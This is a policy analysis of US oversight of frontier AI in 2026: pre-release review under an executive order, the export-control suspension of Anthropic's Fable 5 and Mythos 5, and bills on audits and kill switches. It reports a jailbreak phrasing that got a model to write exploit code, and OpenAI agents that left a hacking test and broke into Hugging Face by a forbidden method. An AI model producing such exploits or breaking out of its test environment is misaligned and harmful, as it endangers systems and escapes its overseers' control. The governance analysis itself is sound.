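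Qiao and colleagues recommend three safeguards against dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse: setting capability thresholds in advance, testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and keeping the ability to shut a system down. China requires testing before deployment and can suspend systems, but it uses both measures mainly to regulate content. South Korea's act requires risk assessment but sets no fixed capability threshold for companies, and Japan's current law requires none of the three safeguards.

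## The United States government begins reviewing models before release, April to November 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump asked AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Less than a year and a half earlier, Trump had cancelled the only federal rule that required developers to report on such models. Congress passed no new law in between. The administration relied on an executive order, on export controls it had never applied to the use of an AI model, and, from August, on a framework it refuses to publish.

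### A model that was too good at hacking

The reversal began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. It could find highly complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the preparation for a cyberattack. By early June it had found thousands of vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It gave the model to only a handful of organisations, for defensive work under its Project Glasswing programme (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

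Britain's AISI tested the model and called it "a step up over previous frontier models", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In an interview that aired on April 15, Fox Business asked Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he said "there should be".

On May 21, the White House withdrew a draft executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Accounts differ on whether the review would have been mandatory. Tech Jack Solutions says it would have been, while SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports only that the draft called on developers to provide their models. The version Trump signed on June 2 is voluntary and allows 30 days.

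### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order deals with one kind of danger, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

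1. The government measures cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

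Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered. The NSA builds the benchmark and the framework with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The three must consult NIST, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. CAISI, the government's main public testing body, is part of NIST and has only an advisory role through it.

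The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose Harrow, the invented company from earlier examples, plans to give a new model to selected banks and hospitals on October 1. The government could start testing on September 1. After October 1, Harrow could sell the model to everyone else whenever it chose, because the order sets no minimum period for the partners' early access.

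The order sets no pass mark for the tests, does not specify what happens if they go badly, and gives nobody a new power to delay a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this limit applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

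The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also pointed out that voluntary review does little if a major developer stays out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. It added that government computers holding details of unreleased models become a target for spies. The order provided no new money, and the government was short of people to do the work. Officials were supposed to hire more cyber specialists through the Tech Force programme, which had hired ten people since its launch in December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

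### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable, for general use, has safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking or dangerous biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private firms had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

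At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a Commerce Department licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit for records on the government's reviews. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

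The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a way of phrasing requests that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, by contrast, said the method exposed a few minor flaws.

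Anthropic later tested its claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but government testers could check it easily because the other models were already available. If the result is right, the letter led to the removal of two models over an ability that hackers could get elsewhere.

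Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes another reason, which an unnamed official gave Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The dates fit this explanation, since Trump's order had given agencies until July 2 to prioritise the defence of those systems, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. But Lutnick cited Anthropic's safeguards when he first eased the restrictions, so the government may have had more than one motive.

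### Is using a model online an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive technologies American companies need a licence to send abroad. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, without first writing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

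Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether export controls cover access to Fable, which depends largely on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in a San Francisco office counts as exporting the code to India.

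Someone who chats with Fable gets much less than that engineer, because they see the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that being able to access a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rules even exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

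The department's best reply is probably that a foreign rival with access to Fable could train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way. But reconstructing source code from object code is a similar risk, and the rules do not treat that risk as a release. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer explaining how to build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. That could justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick's letter named the two models and no category of answers.

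The provisions cited in the letter also fit the ban poorly. One concerns uses by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the ban also covered civilians in other countries, such as a nurse in France. Another allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that this law requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

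The administration had also given up a firmer legal basis a year earlier. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have added a category for model weights to the list of export-controlled items, but the bureau rescinded it in May 2025 because it "stifled American innovation". Even this category would have done little to restrict ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable online. It would mainly have restricted the company's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the flaw. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators did not think existing law covered it.

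Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which could examine the letter's wording, more convincingly calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion LegalTech challenged the directive in court on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made an early ruling less likely, and the government could try the same legal argument again.

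### Anthropic negotiates and OpenAI waits

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Reddie (2026) notes that the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The department dropped the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable was back online worldwide the next day.

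Anthropic had made concessions during the 18 days. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The company promised to give the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks promptly, and provide staff and computing power for official tests. These promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's two best models off the market.

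Anthropic also proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The system would have given the two sides specific criteria to debate in June, though companies should not be the only ones to decide which jailbreaks count as severe.

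OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation by agreeing to a delay. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with officials. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The delay lasted about twelve days, and the government never issued a public order or explained what it had checked.

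### A seven-page framework that nobody may copy

The White House finished its framework by the August 1 deadline and then declined to publish it. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official argued that the government did not have to broadcast information to everyone "just because things are unclassified."

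On August 4, officials went through the document with invited companies. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither of those conditions clearly.
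- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs record who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or switch it off, so testing before release matters more for one than for Fable, which Anthropic disabled within hours. If a company plans to publish the weights of a model that can hack as well as Mythos, the framework as described gives the government no chance to see it first.

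Even the companies taking part in the process have trouble following it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9, says that those who attended the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final text and now rely largely on memory. One participant summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before officials finished the framework.

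Companies that were not invited have even less information. Some in the industry worry that these companies will not volunteer for a review they know nothing about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials had told the invited companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

### What remains unpublished

In August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis, and it sued on September 1. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

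On October 30 the government listed 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) shows from the list that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The remaining record is a May 24 draft of the executive order, which the government cites as its only document on the legal authority for the framework.

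The government justified withholding the framework partly by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with an official's description of it in August as unclassified. The government says it is withholding the partners' names because they come from the laboratories' confidential customer lists.

| Question | What is known | What remains unpublished |
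|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The NSA decides, using a cyber benchmark | The benchmark, the threshold and any list of covered models |
| Who gets early access? | Over 100 American organisations could use Mythos 5 from June 26 | Their names, and how the government chooses partners |
| Can foreign governments take part? | The order does not say | Whether they can be trusted partners, or test a model during the review |
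| What makes a model too dangerous to release? | The order sets no standard | Any standard that officials apply |
| What is the legal basis for stopping one? | Commerce used export controls once | The government's legal reasoning |
| Can a company appeal? | The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court | Whether the framework offers any way to object |

On August 3, five Democratic senators raised most of these questions in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked in particular how a company could present technical evidence and have a decision reconsidered, and what would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. They also warned that unpredictable shutdowns could push customers towards Chinese models.

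The demand for publication extends beyond Trump's opponents. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include progressive groups such as Public Citizen, as well as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's speech in Paris. The signatories accept that the government may have to withhold some passages, but they worry that a rulebook known only to the largest companies will favour those companies over smaller and open-source developers.

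There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would interest foreign spies. Neither reason applies to the deadlines, the officials responsible or the appeal procedure. China's filing system is more open in this respect, since its standards committee publishes the pass marks.

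### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government's reviews amount to a licensing system. He made this case in the think tank's August article and again in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). He concedes that no single step created such a system, but the administration now sets the standards, approves the first customers and tells companies when they may launch. He thinks Anthropic's example leaves other companies little freedom to refuse. He also worries that a president could abuse this power by secretly giving one party's campaign organisation early access to a new model and denying it to the other, or by blocking one company's model while letting through a competitor's in which he or his family had invested.

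Anthropic had its own reasons to fear unfair treatment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. Outsiders cannot tell whether the letter was a punishment, because the decision was secret and no reason was given.

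Taking part is voluntary under the order's text, as the administration says, but companies are not entirely free to refuse, because the government has warned that it can restrict their models. Officials say they asked Anthropic to hold back its models before forcing it to, and Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from a competitor or investor. But when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

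From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed the government's approval to offer Fable and Mythos to foreign users, and in practice to offer them to anyone. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case because OpenAI complied with a request, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Since August, no company is publicly known to have defied the government or been refused, so the evidence for a general licensing system is mostly the threat. Conner's description fits the summer of 2026 well, but whether it still fits depends on a document he cannot read.

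The government had a stronger case for acting quickly in June than many critics allow. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 hacks better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable had put the same underlying model within reach of hundreds of millions of people. If the safeguards had failed, waiting for Congress or even for a public rule could have allowed weeks of attacks on hospitals and banks. A mistaken shutdown would interrupt customers' service for a few weeks, which is less harmful than the irreversible theft of a country's medical records. The government's tests before the launch had not prevented the dispute, which suggests that it needs some power to act after release as well.

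That argument justifies making a decision quickly, but not without explaining it. The government could have shown Anthropic its evidence when it sent the letter and given the company a few days to answer while the models stayed offline. It could also have applied the same test to other models that found the same flaws. Export law was especially ill-suited to this because the letter mentioned only foreigners, while a criminal in the United States is as dangerous as one abroad.

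A narrower emergency power would still let an official suspend a model at once, but the official would have to give the company reasons within days, and the suspension would lapse unless a court or an independent panel extended it. Anthropic wrote on the day of the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner would also let the president restrict a model temporarily, with judicial review, and the five senators want rules written into law. The administration cannot create that authority with another executive order, so the bills before Congress matter more than the secret framework.

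## Bills in Congress to test, audit and shut down frontier models, June to December 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed none of several bills that would give the government clear powers over frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private bodies would assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Department could suspend a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down models. A Senate bill would require companies to give their models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

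### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. Their Great American AI Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's definition of catastrophic risk used the same figures as California's.

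The draft went further than California on outside checks. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes audits twice a year by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would be shielded from liability.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption of state law meant it would do more harm than good as written.

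Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It drops the draft's whistleblower protections, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the best-thought-out part of the original. An employee could still report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but nothing in the bill would stop the employer from firing them for it.

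The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
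| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test mostly fixes a weakness in California's SB 53, which exempts well-funded start-ups with few sales from its heaviest duties. The act's sales threshold is only $50 million over three years, but a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would still stay in the lowest tier.

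A more serious flaw is that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill tells officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were already below 10^26. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained one model above the threshold, but the incident reports and emergency orders cover only frontier models. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" in one clause would fix this.

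### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers in California and the EU largely set their own risk thresholds, so a strict federal minimum could be a significant change.

The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks whether a company followed its own framework. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging the framework itself. For Harrow, the invented company from earlier examples, a verifier would have to decide whether 8 out of 10 simulated break-ins was a sensible limit.

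Under the bill, verifiers should judge mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk well. This standard could also justify a very large risk from a very useful model, including risk to people who get none of the benefit. Aviation and nuclear regulators avoid this by capping the risk itself.

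Verifiers would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that is enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but could not itself stop the model.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date because verifiers' methods, unlike a technical standard written into law, can be updated as the technology changes. His argument answers the worry about premature rules well. The bill's main weakness is that each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid credit rating agencies in the same way, and the agencies gave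 top ratings to securities that soon failed.

The bill has some protection against this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they can lose their licence if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But they would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful, though few firms might take the work without that immunity.

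### How an emergency order would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | A provisional order takes effect, stating its preliminary basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them |
| March 11 | Harrow's last chance to ask for a hearing, at which the department must show adequate evidence |
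| April 10 | Deadline for a decision, if Harrow asked on the last day |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses unless the department renews it on a new finding |

The department would normally have to warn Harrow and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the risk was too urgent. An order could halt training and internal use as well as sales, and would by default extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

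The bill's process is much better than what Anthropic got in June, when the government gave the company ninety minutes and no explanation. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and a list of conditions to meet. It probably would not have had court review, because ordinary review begins only after a final order, and the whole 18-day shutdown of Fable and Mythos would have fallen within the provisional period.

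The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another letter like June's harder to defend, but officials could give a different reason for restricting a model, such as keeping technology from foreign militaries. The clause also would not protect models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

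### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have reached the July breach?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu warned that AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

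The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. These provisions could have worked in the July incident only if the company, the model and the incident itself met the bill's definitions.

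A company is covered if it offers its AI to others and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI easily meets this threshold if "such technology" means all its large models together. If it means each model separately, no new model would be covered in the calendar year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before.

A model qualifies only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. At $2.50 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used for either of the models involved. According to Roll Call, one was a GPT model and the other was not yet released. The unreleased one does not meet the requirement that the company make the technology available to third parties.

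The hardest requirement to meet is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its test was still running.

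The government would then have to show that the event was serious enough. The event is not known to have caused any deaths or $100 million in damage, so the government would probably rely on loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI could argue that the agents pursued the intended goal of solving the exercises, but used a forbidden method.

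The Kill Switch Act would therefore probably not have covered the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the same two obstacles: the breach happened during a structured test, and the model was unreleased. Homeland Security could not remove the first obstacle, because the bill lets it revise who and what is covered but not the definition of an incident, which excludes structured tests. Congress could limit that exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test environment.

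OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, so even if the bill had applied, the company's report would not have been due until August 3, almost two weeks after it told the public. An order can also be issued only after an incident has occurred.

The FRONTIER Act does better on reporting. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if it happens during a test and injures no one. If one of the models had used more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI's report would have been due by July 22. It might have been due much earlier, because in late May a team at the company saw agents reaching the internet. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but if this counted as one, the government would have heard about it about six weeks before the break-in.

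The FRONTIER Act's shutdown power would have been difficult to use because the Commerce Department would have needed to find a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### Giving the government the model before release

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published in July, would require companies to let the government test frontier models before release, which neither House bill would do. A company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Warner and Senator Brian Schatz have also proposed an AI Safety Board in a separate bill.

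Warner's Secure AI Development Act covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts would work out how to measure this. The bill has no compute threshold, so it could include efficiently trained models that the FRONTIER Act would miss. It also makes no exception for open-weight models, which the White House's unpublished framework leaves out.

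However, the government could not refuse permission, and the company could release the model after 21 days whatever the tests found. The NSA would offer voluntary security advice. A company that skipped the process would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, but withdrawal would not recover weights that people had already downloaded.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Secure AI Development Act |
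|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger developers | Over $100 million of compute and $500 million in yearly revenue | Dangerous capabilities |
| Outside testing | Auditors and licensed verifiers | None | NSA, for 21 days before release |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days | Voluntary |
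| Power to stop a model | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, after a covered incident | Only if the company skipped the NSA's review |
| Maximum daily penalty | $1 million per violation, or $10 million for defying an order | $2 million, or $20 million for defying an order | At least $100,000, with no stated maximum |
| Agency | Commerce | Homeland Security | NSA, with a registry at NIST |
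| State laws | Overrides those on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | No preemption | No preemption in its testing rules |

In December, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing, as OpenAI had earlier in the year. Large developers would benefit from a single federal test that customers trust, and the delay from testing would hurt smaller rivals more. Even so, the two companies' support weakens the argument that mandatory testing is unworkable.

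The bills would be stronger combined than any one of them alone. Warner's bill would let the government find a dangerous capability before a model is released, and the FRONTIER Act would let it act on the finding.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, published a proposal for an industry-funded AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and their fees pay for its staff. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

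A body funded by AI developers could hire more expert staff than a government office, because it could pay salaries closer to what developers pay. It would also avoid the weakness of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, because a company that disliked its inspector could not hire another.

The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The risk would be greater in AI because a frontier AI regulator might depend for funding on five or six companies that also employ most of the experts it could recruit. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one matters much to its budget.

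FINRA has safeguards that could also limit industry influence over a similar body for AI. People from outside the industry hold more seats on its board than the firms do, the SEC has to approve most of its rules, and firms can appeal its penalties to the SEC. The AI body would also need fees set by law, so that a company could not threaten to withhold money, and a waiting period before its inspectors could work for a developer.

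The law also limits private regulators. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power without supervision. An industry-funded AI regulator could therefore test models and recommend a shutdown, but a public official would probably have to order it.

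### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law.

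Under the preemption clause, states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. California's protection for whistleblowers might also survive, since the clause does not mention whistleblowers. It is unclear whether California could order an emergency shutdown, as Newsom's November recommendations propose, because the bill's grant of exclusive power to restrict models binds only federal officials.

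Trahan changed her position on November 19. According to Broadband Breakfast, a new outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the Act does and override weaker ones, so the Act would set a federal minimum. No bill text had followed by the end of November.

A federal floor would require courts to decide whether state or federal law is stronger. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is clearly weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. Fines are harder to compare because New York's maximum of $3 million per violation is higher than the federal $1 million, but the federal fine grows every day. A floor would work better if judges compared the laws duty by duty, and the final text should require this.

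The November elections strengthened the case for a federal floor. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Lieu, elected to the party's fourth-highest House post, has said he would reject a federal ceiling. He wants the Kill Switch Act passed before January, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the full House by September 17.

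In September Semafor reported that only a bill by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. Thune, as majority leader, controls what the Senate votes on. Cruz described the bill as addressing biological and nuclear threats, which would make it narrower than the House bills. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework on catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

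### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, so a company could argue in court that publishing a model's weights is speech. In the closest cases, federal appeals courts held around 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But in 2001 one of those courts upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

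A model's weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read, and people want them for what they do. A ban on releasing weights that can guide an attack on a power grid would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge if it targeted that ability. A rule that targeted a model's political opinions would be much more likely to fail. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

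If a court did treat weights as speech, an order against releasing them would be a prior restraint (the government blocking a publication in advance), which courts rarely allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, however, a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere, a practical problem that any attempt to hold back open weights would also face.

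Where the law allows officials to review speech in advance, the Supreme Court has required since 1965 that the delay be short, that the government carry the burden of proof and that a court decide promptly. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government, but it is vulnerable on the requirement for a prompt court decision because, for up to 45 days, a developer could apparently go to court only to argue that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. The Kill Switch Act lets a company go straight to a federal appeals court, but orders issued under it have no expiry date. Congress could combine direct access to an appeals court with orders that expire.

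Courts might also strike down disclosure requirements. The government can usually require companies to publish plain facts about their products, but in 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish the company's opinion of catastrophic risk, whether imposed by a state or Congress, seems more open to challenge than a duty to report a theft of model weights. If courts struck down the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules but left its preemption clause standing, the country would have neither the federal rules nor the state ones.

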